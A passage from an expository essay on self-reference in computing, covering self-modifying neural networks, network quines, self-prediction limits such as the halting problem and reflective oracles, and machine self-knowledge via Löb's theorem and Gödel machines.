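Schmidhuber called the network "introspective" but also described the paper as a thought experiment, and he reported no trials. For *n* connections, his derivation requires work proportional to *n*² log *n* at every step, which is on the order of ten million operations for 1,000 connections. The network reads one weight per step, so a full list of 1,000 weights takes 1,000 steps. If it changes weights in the meantime, the list may mix old and new values and describe a network that never existed.

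Almost three decades later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built and tested a faster version, with Schmidhuber as a co-author. It has no addresses. The network's weights form a table, or matrix, *W*. Multiplying the input by *W* produces the ordinary output and three other things: a key, a query and a learning rate. The network then changes *W* in three steps:

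1. It multiplies *W* by the query, which gives a list of numbers **v**.
2. It multiplies *W* by the key, which gives another list, **u**.
3. It adjusts *W* so that the key will in future produce something closer to **v** than to **u**.

In symbols, with σ for the function that turns the learning rate β into a number between 0 and 1, and φ for one that turns a key or query into positive shares that add up to 1:

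```
v = W φ(query)
u = W φ(key)
new W = W + σ(β) × (v − u) ⊗ φ(key)
```

The symbol ⊗ means that each column of *W* changes in proportion to its share in the key. If the key's whole share is on column 1, the query's whole share is on column 2, and σ(β) is 0.5, then column 1 becomes the average of the two columns. In practice the shares are spread out, so every column changes a little. Gradient descent sets only the starting values of *W*.

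Irie and colleagues trained one model on six video games and tested it on new levels. It scored 20.0 on a standard scale, compared with 15.3 for a nearly identical model without self-modification. When they reset the weight changes at fixed intervals, the score dropped to 16.1. These comparisons are good evidence that the changes were useful. There is less evidence that a network benefits from being able to change *all* of its weights, because DeltaNet, in which a network with fixed weights reprograms a second network, scored 18.6, and scores varied by almost 2 points between runs. The self-modifying model did better than DeltaNet when an image test suddenly switched from handwritten characters to photographs (53.3 against 50.4 per cent), but slightly worse on the photographs alone with five labelled examples of each class.

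The model uses its own weights at every step but never reports them. The list **v** goes straight into the update and doesn't appear in the output. Irie and colleagues also watched the updates, but found that the strength of the changes stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 and was difficult to interpret further.

### A neuron that holds the whole matrix

Handling weights one at a time is slow and has other drawbacks. Bukatin and Anthony (2017) point out in *Dataflow Matrix Machines as a Model of Computations with Linear Streams* that networks that encode a weight's row and column in ordinary activations are often complicated and fragile, because a small change can make them refer to something else. In their design, neurons can exchange whole matrices instead of single numbers. One neuron, called Self, outputs the matrix of all the network's weights, and the network uses Self's latest output as its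 weights in the next step.

Other neurons can read this matrix and send changes to Self, which adds them to what it already holds. *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2018) describes a network in which repeatedly adding a few constant changes sends a wave of connections through the matrix. Dataflow matrix machines can also copy parts of themselves.

The matrix is exact and up to date, and it covers Self's own connections. It records only the strength of each connection, not the signals that pass along it, so it avoids Royce's regress, in which the matrix would contain Self, which would contain the matrix, and so on. For example, Self is connected to itself with a weight of 1, and the matrix records this as the number 1 rather than as a smaller copy of the matrix.

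Self can do this only because the design allows a single neuron to hold and transmit a matrix of any size. Von Neumann would have objected that such a part already performs most of the task. The matrix also leaves out the code for what each neuron computes. In Bukatin and Anthony's implementation, its labels refer to functions that are written in the programming language Clojure and stored elsewhere.

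### A program that trains its own author

Schmidgall took the third route in 2021. His network outputs the text of the program that trains it:

1. The program reads its own source code and keeps a copy in memory.
2. It creates a network with random weights and trains it to output the code one character at a time. Each output becomes part of the next input, so the network never sees the stored copy.
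3. When the network gets the whole text right, the program saves the network's version as a new file and runs it. The new program then trains a network of its own.

The program uses self-inspection to get the right answers, but the trained network produces the text from its own weights. The text describes the program, not those weights. Every generation starts from new random weights, so, as Schmidgall notes, each network will probably end up with different ones. Thousands of networks could output the same text, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which network produced it.

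A programmer would have to remove every source of chance to make the text a complete description of the weights. Schmidgall's program uses random numbers for the starting weights, for eight noise inputs, and for choosing characters during training. If the program includes a line that sets the seed for these numbers to, say, 42, and the computer carries out every operation the same way each time, every run produces identical weights.

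This lets a trained network describe itself exactly without solving *F*(*w*) = *w*. The program needs its own text, which it can read from a file or build by Kleene's construction, but it doesn't need to include any weights. Its author can choose the seed before training starts. If training succeeds, the network outputs a text that, when run, recreates the network with identical weights. The description is complete only for an interpreter that can train networks as well as run them, so it leaves more work to the interpreter than a list of weights does.

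A network with millions of weights could also easily memorise a recipe for them in the form of a 10-kilobyte program, even though it couldn't memorise the weights one by one. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of two bits per weight, so the program would take up the capacity of about 40,000 weights.

### When the recipe is short and when it works

The recipe is short in Schmidgall's case because the program is its own training data. Most networks learn from other data, which the recipe has to include. The weights of Karpathy's small language model take up about 17 kilobytes in a 32-bit format, while the names it learned from take up roughly 200, so the weights are the shorter description. The same is true of large language models, whose training text usually runs to trillions of tokens. Their recipes are short only if the reader already has the data, because the recipe can then just specify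 which data to use and in what order.

The seed is not always enough either, because computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Large training runs split their sums among many processors, which may add up the parts in a different order each time. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. An exact recipe therefore also has to fix the order of operations, either directly or by specifying the hardware and software in enough detail.

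Even with a perfect training recipe, a reader has to repeat the whole training run to find the weight at position 4,017, whereas Chang and Lipson's network can approximate its own weight at a given position in one forward pass.

Recipes do have an advantage for inheritance. In a second experiment, Schmidgall let each program produce two offspring with small random changes to settings such as the learning rate and the number of neurons. At most 16 programs could run at once, so when there was no room, a new program replaced the oldest. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time a program needed to reproduce fell from 175 seconds to 41. The changes persisted because they were in the text, as von Neumann required of mutations. However, the programs could change only the few settings that Schmidgall had selected.

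### Whose machinery counts?

Schmidgall objected that network quines depend on outside machinery for training and copying. He thought his own program avoided this problem, writing that it has "no dependencies other than itself" while it replicates.

Schmidgall's network outputs more of the machinery because its text includes the training procedure. But like every quine, the text still needs an interpreter, and in the evolution experiment it also needed a separate program to decide which processes to stop. The two designs draw the line between the description and its interpreter in different places. Schmidgall's text leaves the weights to chance, whereas Chang and Lipson's network estimates them but omits the training.

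Depending on an interpreter thus can't disqualify any of these descriptions. The test is whether the outside machinery supplies the facts that the system is supposed to provide. A Python interpreter runs every program by the same rules, so it supplies no facts about this particular quine. In Gabor's experiments, by contrast, the outside program gives the network the value of each weight, which the network then reports.

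### An agent with access to its weight file

Many language models now work as agents that can run commands on a computer. Suppose someone asks such an agent for its weight at position 4,017, and the file with its weights is on the same machine. The agent can look up the number with a one-line program and will probably answer correctly. It could do the same with any other model's file. A correct answer shows that the agent can use a computer and can identify its own file.

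An agent running on a compressed version of its model, like the one Willison tried, might find the uncompressed file, report its contents accurately, and still be wrong about the weights it is using. If someone replaced the file while the model was running, the agent would report the new numbers, like the thermostat that prints its code from a file.

The agent can produce a complete specification of itself without reading the file. A copy command duplicates all 27 billion weights of a model like Willison's without putting any of them in the context window. Reading them as text, at perhaps five tokens per weight, would fill a window of 65,536 tokens about two million times.

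Without the file, the agent would have to give the value from memory, and a correct answer would be much more surprising. If it got many such answers right, and the numbers weren't in its training data or prompt, the information would have to be in the weights.

An agent with the training code, data and seed could in theory recover the number by training the model again, at enormous expense. The recipe is more useful for other questions, such as which texts the agent learned from and the date of the latest one. Those facts would be very hard to find in a list of 27 billion numbers.

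## Can a system with its full code predict its own behaviour?

Some programs can predict everything they will ever do. But Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own code, so we can also build programs that compute a prediction of their own behaviour and then do something different. It follows that no program can predict the behaviour of every other program.

### The contrary program

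Suppose someone claims to have a universal predictor, a program that reads the source code of any other program and always answers 0 or 1. If the other program prints 0 or 1, the answer has to match. If it prints something else or never finishes, any answer will do.

The contrary program refutes this claim in three steps:

1. It builds its own complete source code by Kleene's construction.
2. It runs the predictor on that code.
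3. It prints 1 if the predictor answers 0, and 0 if the predictor answers 1.

If *P* is the predictor and *e* the contrary program, then *e* prints 1 − *P*(*e*). The prediction is correct only if *P*(*e*) equals 1 − *P*(*e*), which requires *P*(*e*) to be one half, but the predictor can output only 0 or 1.

Take a crude predictor that answers 1 if the source code has an odd number of characters and 0 if it has an even number. In Python, this is `len(x) % 2`, the remainder after dividing the length by two. The three-line `build` procedure from the section on Kleene's theorem turns the task of printing the opposite into this program:

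```
x = "x = 'x = %r\\n' % x + x\nprint(1 - len(x) % 2)"
x = 'x = %r\n' % x + x
print(1 - len(x) % 2)
```

The program has 97 characters, so the predictor returns 1 and the program prints 0. A programmer could replace `len(x) % 2` with a more sophisticated predictor, and the program would still print the opposite of what the predictor returns.

Anyone can run the program and see that it outputs 0. A better predictor could also predict the 0, but there would be another program that does the opposite of what that predictor predicts.

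The proof assumes that the contrary program can run the predictor and that the predictor always returns an answer. The second assumption matters because an interpreter can predict a program's output by running the program, and it is never wrong. But a contrary program that asks an interpreter for a prediction never receives one, for the same reason that a self-simulating program without a step limit never finishes.

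### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, two years before Kleene published his theorem, the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever finish. The recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a checker could read any program's code and always answer "finishes" or "never finishes". The theorem lets us write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops at once if the answer is "never finishes", so either answer is wrong.

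In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no program can always determine whether a given program outputs 7 for at least one input. A contrary program would run the supposed test on its own code, then output 8 for every input if the result is yes, and 7 if it is no. For any other such property, it would imitate a program that lacks the property if the result is yes, and one that has it if the result is no.

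Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `print`. It also doesn't cover whether a program finishes within a million steps, which a computer can find out by running it for that long. A program that has its own code can therefore measure and search that code, but no general method can work out from the code everything the program will do.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) applies Kleene's theorem to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He proves that, mathematically, the computer running that simulation could be one of our own. He also uses Rice's theorem to derive limits on such simulations.

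All these results are about general methods. They don't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. For example, `print(7)` obviously prints 7.

### How long a prediction takes

Even a program that never contradicts a prediction can't predict itself by simulating its whole run step by step, because the real run always takes longer than the run it simulates, as with the self-simulating program in the section on Kleene's theorem. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes a related argument that a computer simulating the universe it is part of would have to simulate itself simulating the universe, and so on.

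This argument doesn't apply to programs whose output can be found by a shortcut. A program that always prints 7 can first print "I will print 7" without simulating anything. A less trivial program, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time, can first use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 to print the total, 500,000,500,000. The prediction takes three operations, compared with about a million for the full run.

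A system that is often idle has another shortcut, because it can skip the waiting when it predicts itself. The thermostat from the first section checks the temperature once a minute and otherwise waits. Given a forecast of the next ten readings, it could work out in a fraction of a second whether its heater will be on at 2:10. A later section describes experiments that test whether language models have shortcuts for predicting their own behaviour.

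Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, extended the time limit from simulation to every general method of prediction. He considered "deciders", programs that answer numbered yes-or-no problems within a set time that depends on the size of the problem. If a decider runs out of time, its answer counts as no.

A table of all the deciders' answers has a row for each decider and a column for each problem. If a program could work out any entry within the time limit, a programmer could write a new decider that answers each problem *k* with the opposite of decider *k*'s answer. The new decider would also meet the time limit, so it would have its own row in the table, row *m*. Its answer to problem *m* would then have to be the opposite of its answer to problem *m*, which is impossible.

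*Free agency and determinism* (2021) points out that a program can still predict every time-limited decision. Lloyd's argument shows only that the program must sometimes take longer to predict a decision than the decider takes to make it.

Lloyd concluded that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". That is true of a complete step-by-step simulation, but his proof doesn't rule out shortcuts for predicting some decisions, and his own example suggests they exist. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but he always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

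The same gap affects the test in Lloyd's title. The test has four questions: are you a decider, could a computer in principle simulate your reasoning, can you at least partly simulate yourself, and can you predict your own decisions? Lloyd says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. That follows only if the last question is about *all* of one's decisions. Someone who knows he always orders the same lunch can truthfully say that he can predict that decision.

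### Predictions that can't be computed or can't be announced

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone enters the prediction "green", and green if they enter "red". The person who enters the prediction is bound to be wrong, but anyone else who knows which prediction will be entered can easily tell which light will flash.

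The box imposes a different limit from the halting problem. A correct prediction about the box is easy to compute, but nobody can announce it to the box, whereas no program can solve the halting problem even if its answers stay secret. Ismael criticises Lloyd on similar grounds. Even if people could quickly predict their own decisions, they could use the prediction to decide the opposite, so the speed of the calculation isn't the main obstacle.

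Philosophers have debated both limits in connection with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix everything that happens later. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature could calculate the entire future. He didn't consider what would happen if that intellect were part of nature.

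In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) summarises his three arguments, including that a machine can't describe its own act of describing and that it can't hold enough information about itself. Quines show that a program can fully describe its own fixed code, but a machine's changing state may still prevent it from fully predicting itself.

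In his remaining argument, Popper uses the logician Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to suggest that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the machine answer every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

Donald MacKay, a British neuroscientist, argued from 1960 onwards that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. If she learned of a prediction of what she would choose and believed it, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer hold. MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not she believed it.

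Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible, because people's actions normally depend on what happened to them before, including what someone told them. A prediction in a sealed envelope can be true even if opening the envelope would have made it false. MacKay's argument does show that an observer can hold a correct belief about a person's choice that the person could not adopt without making it false.

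**Scriven.** Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, made a stronger claim, that some predictions are impossible even if nobody announces them. His subject has to meet three conditions:

- She chooses rationally between at least two options.
- Proving the predictor wrong matters more to her than which option she gets. If tea is worth 5 to her and coffee 3, spoiling the prediction must be worth more than 2.
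- She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out what it implies before she has to choose.

Suppose the information correctly implies that she will choose tea. She can work this out too, so she chooses coffee, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction at all. He distinguished this case, where no correct prediction can be made from the information, from one where someone can make a prediction but has to keep it secret.

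But in a deterministic world, complete information about the present implies what she will choose. Rummens and Cuypers say that Scriven confused what information implies with what someone inside the world can deduce from it.

According to Rummens and Cuypers, David Lewis and Jane Richardson traced the problem in 1966 to how fast the predictor and the subject can calculate. As the time argument above shows, if each simulates the other, each calculation has to take longer than the other. They can't both finish in time, so Scriven can't simply assume that both have all the time they need.

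Rummens and Cuypers remove the race in their own version. The predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. The subject then reads the slip and chooses the other number. A correct prediction would have to satisfy *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution, however much computing power the predictor has.

Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the subject will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, the subject would choose 0. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because the subject couldn't react to a prediction made there.

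Rummens and Cuypers conclude that no predictor inside a deterministic universe can predict everything in it. But the predictor in the example knows what will happen and could put the right answer in a sealed envelope, so the example is less damaging to prediction than their conclusion may suggest. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, similarly objects that the paradox shows only that one can't predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

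Rummens and Cuypers accept that a predictor can often ignore its own influence. An astronomer's calculations, for example, have a negligible effect on the orbit of Jupiter. They add that complete isolation is impossible, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range.

Ismael gives a further reason why no one inside the world could be Laplace's intellect. To be certain what will happen here in one second, a predictor would need to know about events up to 300,000 kilometres away, because light from them could arrive in time to make a difference. But news of those events can't travel faster than light either, so it can't reach the predictor before their effects could. This limit concerns what a predictor can know about its surroundings, so it doesn't affect a program that already has its code and all of its input.

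The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that doesn't require a system to do the opposite of what is predicted. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats prediction, observation and memory as forms of inference by physical devices, and proves limits that hold whatever the laws of physics are. In the simplest example, a device that must answer yes or no is asked whether its answer to that same question will be "no", and either reply is wrong.

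In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert argues that Laplace could not get around this by building a second intellect to handle the questions that defeat the first, with an overseer to choose between them, because the theorem would then apply to the whole group.

### A contrary experiment

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a laboratory version of the contrary program. A controller sends a single photon through an interferometer, an arrangement of mirrors that splits and recombines light. In the ideal case, one setting always sends the photon to detector 0 and another always sends it to detector 1.

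The controller uses Kleene's theorem to get a full description of the experiment. It then runs a predictor on that description and chooses the setting that sends the photon to the opposite detector from the one predicted. The predictor must answer by a deadline, so it can't avoid being wrong by running forever. The argument doesn't depend on quantum randomness.

Wani and colleagues propose an engineering rule for avoiding this failure, which they call a "Gödel-safe" architecture. A controller may store or check the description of the current run and use it to set up later runs, but no analysis of that description may influence the outcome of the same run. This excludes some useful designs, because a controller that corrects its own errors may need to act on its predictions immediately.

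For other systems, a prediction can remain correct if the system does not respond to it or never receives it. The thermostat reacts only to the temperature, so displaying "heater on at 2:10" does not change when the heater comes on, as long as nobody in the building reacts to the display.

A time limit can help too. Suppose a predictor runs any program for at most a million steps, then reports the output or "unfinished". Its report is correct for every program, including a contrary program built from the predictor. The contrary program can't finish until it has computed the predictor's answer, which takes more than a million steps, so "unfinished" is the correct report.

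### Forecasts that come true once announced

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can sometimes keep a prediction correct by allowing for how people will react to it.

Suppose 60 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but she loses a quarter of a point to her opponent for every point by which a published forecast of her vote exceeds 50 per cent. If the forecast is 60 per cent, she gets 57.5 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is *p*, she gets 60 − 0.25 × (*p* − 50), which equals *p* when *p* is 58, so a published forecast of 58 per cent is correct.

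An election forecast that stays correct after voters see it is a fixed point, like the weights of a neural network quine. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists if the vote changes continuously with the forecast. A program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted has no fixed point because its output jumps from 1 to 0.

Scriven pointed out that voters' reactions can also change abruptly as the forecast changes. Suppose 55 per cent of voters support a candidate, but some of her supporters, making up 10 per cent of all voters, switch sides if a forecast puts her above 50 per cent. She then gets 45 per cent after any forecast above 50 and 55 per cent after any other, so no forecast can be correct. If only 3 per cent of all voters switched, a forecast of 52 per cent would be correct. Scriven added that Simon's method works because the forecaster knows how people would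 have voted without a forecast and how they will react to one, while the voters know neither. A single voter who knew both could deliberately spoil an exact prediction.

If someone always fulfils the predictions revealed to them, every prediction is a fixed point. Ismael thinks decisions resemble this case. A machine asked "What answer are you about to display?" can't answer falsely, because whatever it displays is the answer. Similarly, people can't be wrong about what they decide, and their decisions usually affect what they do. She uses this to explain the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's contrast between "I'm going to be sick", which is a prediction, and "I'm going to go for a walk", which expresses an intention.

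A program can also predict its own behaviour by printing a plan and then carrying it out. It can do this without access to its own code, so a correct self-prediction isn't evidence of self-description.

### Answering with a coin toss

The equation *P*(*e*) = 1 − *P*(*e*) has a solution, one half, if predictions can be probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) develops this idea. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine's probability of printing 1 is above some threshold. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

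A machine might query whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 50 per cent, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If its probability of printing 1 were above 50 per cent, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never print 1.
- If the probability were below 50 per cent, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always print 1.
- If the probability is exactly 50 per cent, the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the machine then prints 1 half the time.

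Only the last case is consistent. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle gives consistent answers for all such machines at once.

Scriven had argued that a contrary person could defeat statistical predictions too. If she is predicted to do something *r* per cent of the time, she can do it 100 − *r* per cent of the time. This fails when *r* is 50, although a person who reads "50 per cent" could still decide to do the same thing every time. The machine can't respond in this way because it receives only yes-or-no answers, and the oracle's answers are random exactly at the threshold.

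The same approach works for players who try to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever pair of moves is predicted, one player would do better by switching. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players the same reflective oracle, which lets them reason about each other without an endless regress.

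*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) requires a reflective oracle to give answers even about machines that never finish, and no ordinary program can be such an oracle. If one could, its answers at the 50 per cent threshold would provide a universal predictor, which the contrary program rules out. However, some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle on the right values, though in general no one can tell when they have settled.

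### Which self-predictions are possible?

Having one's full code guarantees neither success nor failure at self-prediction. The outcome depends on the method, the time available and how the system reacts to the prediction:

| Prediction | Possible? |
|---|---|
| A program's correct answer, every time, about the behaviour of any program | No |
| A report, during a run, based on a step-by-step simulation of that whole run | No |
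| A program's prediction of its own output by a shortcut | Yes, for some programs |
| A definite prediction announced to a system that always does the opposite | No |
| The same prediction, kept from that system | Yes, if the predictor has enough information and time |
| An announced forecast to which people react gradually | Yes, if the forecaster knows how they will react |
| The probability that a contrary machine prints 1 | Yes, with a reflective oracle, which no ordinary program can be |

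## Can a machine know both its own code and that its beliefs are true?

An idealised machine that believes nothing false can know either exactly which program it is or that all its beliefs are true, but not both. Alexander (2011) proves this in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*.

### What the machine knows

The machine is a program that prints sentences one after another, forever. "Knowing" a sentence means eventually printing it. The sentences are about whole numbers and the machine's own knowledge, which the language expresses with the symbol K. For example, K(1 + 1 = 2) means "I know that 1 + 1 = 2".

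Alexander's machine meets these conditions:

- It knows the basic truths of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers.
- If it knows φ and also knows "if φ, then ψ", it knows ψ.
- It knows that it meets the conditions above.
- It is *factive*, which means that everything it knows is true. In symbols, K(φ) → φ.

A machine can be factive without knowing that it is. A machine that knows its own factivity prints "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ. A machine that prints exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is factive, but it does not print this sentence for every φ.

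A machine knows its own code if, for some particular program *e*, it prints "I know φ exactly if program *e* prints φ" for every φ. An ordinary quine does less, because it prints its own text without stating that the text is its own.

### Why the two kinds of knowledge conflict

The logician William Reinhardt discovered the conflict in the 1980s. Suppose a machine knows that it is factive and that it is program *e*. Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly if program *e* never prints G. The machine can then reason as follows:

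1. Suppose G is false. Then program *e* prints G, so I know G.
2. Everything I know is true, so G is true, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Therefore G is true.

This argument uses only arithmetic, the machine's factivity and the fact that the machine is program *e*. The machine knows all three and draws every conclusion that follows from them, so it prints G. But then program *e* prints G, which makes G false.

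A machine that doesn't know its own factivity can't take step 2. It never prints G, so G is true. Anyone outside the machine who knows that it is factive can work this out.

### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know that everything it knows is true and also know that it is some program, as long as it doesn't know which one. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, stresses the difference between "I know that there is a program that I am" and "there is a program that I know I am". Similarly, someone can know that some ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

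Carlson's machine can write a sentence like G for every program, but it can't tell which one is about itself, so the argument above doesn't apply. Proving that no other contradiction arises was much harder. The statement "everything I know is true" is part of what the machine knows, so its truth depends partly on itself. Carlson divided the machine's knowledge into levels and showed how to collapse them into one. This required sophisticated results about the ordinals, according to *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013).

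These theorems grew out of a debate about human minds. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner replies that, under the assumptions both sides usually make, an ideal mathematician could be a machine and know that she is one, but she couldn't know which machine she is.

In conversations that Hao Wang recorded, Gödel said that if a computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, we wouldn't know both its exact specification and that it works correctly. Carlson's machine doesn't know its own specification. Alexander later built one that does, but it doesn't know that it works correctly.

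### A machine that knows its code

The construction in Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, has four steps, here slightly simplified:

1. For every number *n*, write a list of axioms, Σ(*n*). It contains arithmetic, the general principles of knowledge except factivity, and the claim "I know φ exactly if program *n* prints φ" for every φ. It also states that the machine knows each of these axioms.
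2. Some program prints all the consequences of Σ(*n*). A computer can write this program for any given *n*. Let *f*(*n*) be its index.
3. For most values of *n*, the axioms are wrong about which program the machine is. If program *n* prints nothing, for example, Σ(*n*) implies that the machine knows nothing, yet program *f*(*n*) prints endlessly many sentences.
4. Kleene's recursion theorem gives an *n* for which programs *n* and *f*(*n*) print the same sentences. Program *n* therefore prints exactly the consequences of axioms that identify the machine as program *n*, and this time they are right.

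Alexander then checked that every axiom in this Σ(*n*) is true. True axioms have only true consequences, so the machine is factive, although it can't reach this conclusion itself.

If we add factivity to the axioms, the four steps still produce a program whose axioms identify it correctly, but by Reinhardt's argument those axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms imply every sentence in the language, so the machine prints them all, including 0 = 1 and the statement that whatever it knows is true.

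The machine's designer finds a suitable *n* and puts it into the axioms, so the machine doesn't discover its code by examining itself. The recursion theorem guarantees that programs *n* and *f*(*n*) behave the same, but not that their texts are the same. Strictly speaking, then, the machine knows only that program *n* prints the same sentences as it does, which would also be true if it were running program *f*(*n*).

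### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb found a closely related limit on formal systems, which derive sentences from axioms. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts that Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, the opposite of Gödel's. Löb's theorem answers the question for any system that includes Peano arithmetic. If such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ.

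To prove the theorem, take a sentence L that is true exactly if "L is provable" implies φ.

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove "L is provable". Together with L, this gives φ, so φ is provable.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". It follows that if L is provable, then φ, which is what L states. The system has therefore proved L.
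4. It can check this proof too, so it proves "L is provable", and from that φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which states that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* points out that the theorem also holds for knowledge under certain conditions. Alexander's machine meets them because it can replace "I know" with "program *n* prints" and so construct L. It therefore knows "if I know φ, then φ" only when it already knows φ. Carlson's machine doesn't know its own code, so it doesn't know which program to name and can't make this replacement. This allows it to know its own factivity.

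Aldini, Fano and Graziani describe an apparent exception in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?* They give a sentence φ for which a machine that knows its own code also knows "if I know φ, then φ". Their φ is true exactly if the machine knows it, like the sentences Henkin asked about, so by Löb's theorem the machine already knows φ. They suggest that a machine that knows which universal program it is thereby knows its factivity, but their derivation covers only φ.

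### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Its axioms describe how each instruction changes the hardware, what is known about the environment, and the goal, which is usually to maximise expected future reward. They also describe the initial program, which includes the axioms themselves, but this is no more circular than a quine.

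One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds both, it runs the new program, which may overwrite all of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber proved that such a switch is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later, since the value of continuing the search already includes those alternatives. But the theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. From inconsistent axioms, the machine could prove that any change is an improvement, even erasing all its software. If the axioms are consistent, the machine can't prove that they are, so, like Alexander's machine, it knows its own code but not its own soundness.

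The machine can still make some improvements despite this. If a new routine steers a robot along the same path in half the time, the machine can prove that the two routines produce the same movements and compare their speeds. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof search. That case is less clear, because finding proofs sooner is useful only if the resulting changes are real improvements, and the machine can't prove in general that what it proves is true.

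*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes this difficulty for any machine that rewrites its own code. Such a machine can't confirm that its present reasoning is correct, let alone its future reasoning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises a result by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about agents that build successors. If each agent has to prove that its successor's theory is consistent, the successor's theory must be weaker than its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

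In Koellner's examples, third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent could start such a series with third-order arithmetic and approve a successor that uses second-order arithmetic, and this successor could approve one that uses Peano arithmetic. Each successor could prove less than its predecessor.

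The obstacle also affects real software. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) formalised a copy of HOL, a logic used in proof-checking programs, inside HOL itself. To show that whatever the copy proves is true, they needed an additional assumption about very large infinite sets. The same assumption can't be used within the copy to show the same for a further copy.

### Relying on something else

A machine can still know that *other* machines are truthful. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) constructs an infinite series of theories, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each one correctly states the code of every theory in the series, including its own, and the truth of all those with lower numbers. For example, theory 3 states that theories 0, 1 and 2 are true, but not that it is true itself.

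In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) uses a separate checker to approve changes to a system. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but it takes effect only if it comes with a proof that the checker accepts. In her example, an interpreter accepts a new rule under which `(2 3 4)` means 2 × 3 × 4, because all existing programs work as before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system doesn't have to certify its own reasoning, but its users have to trust the checker.

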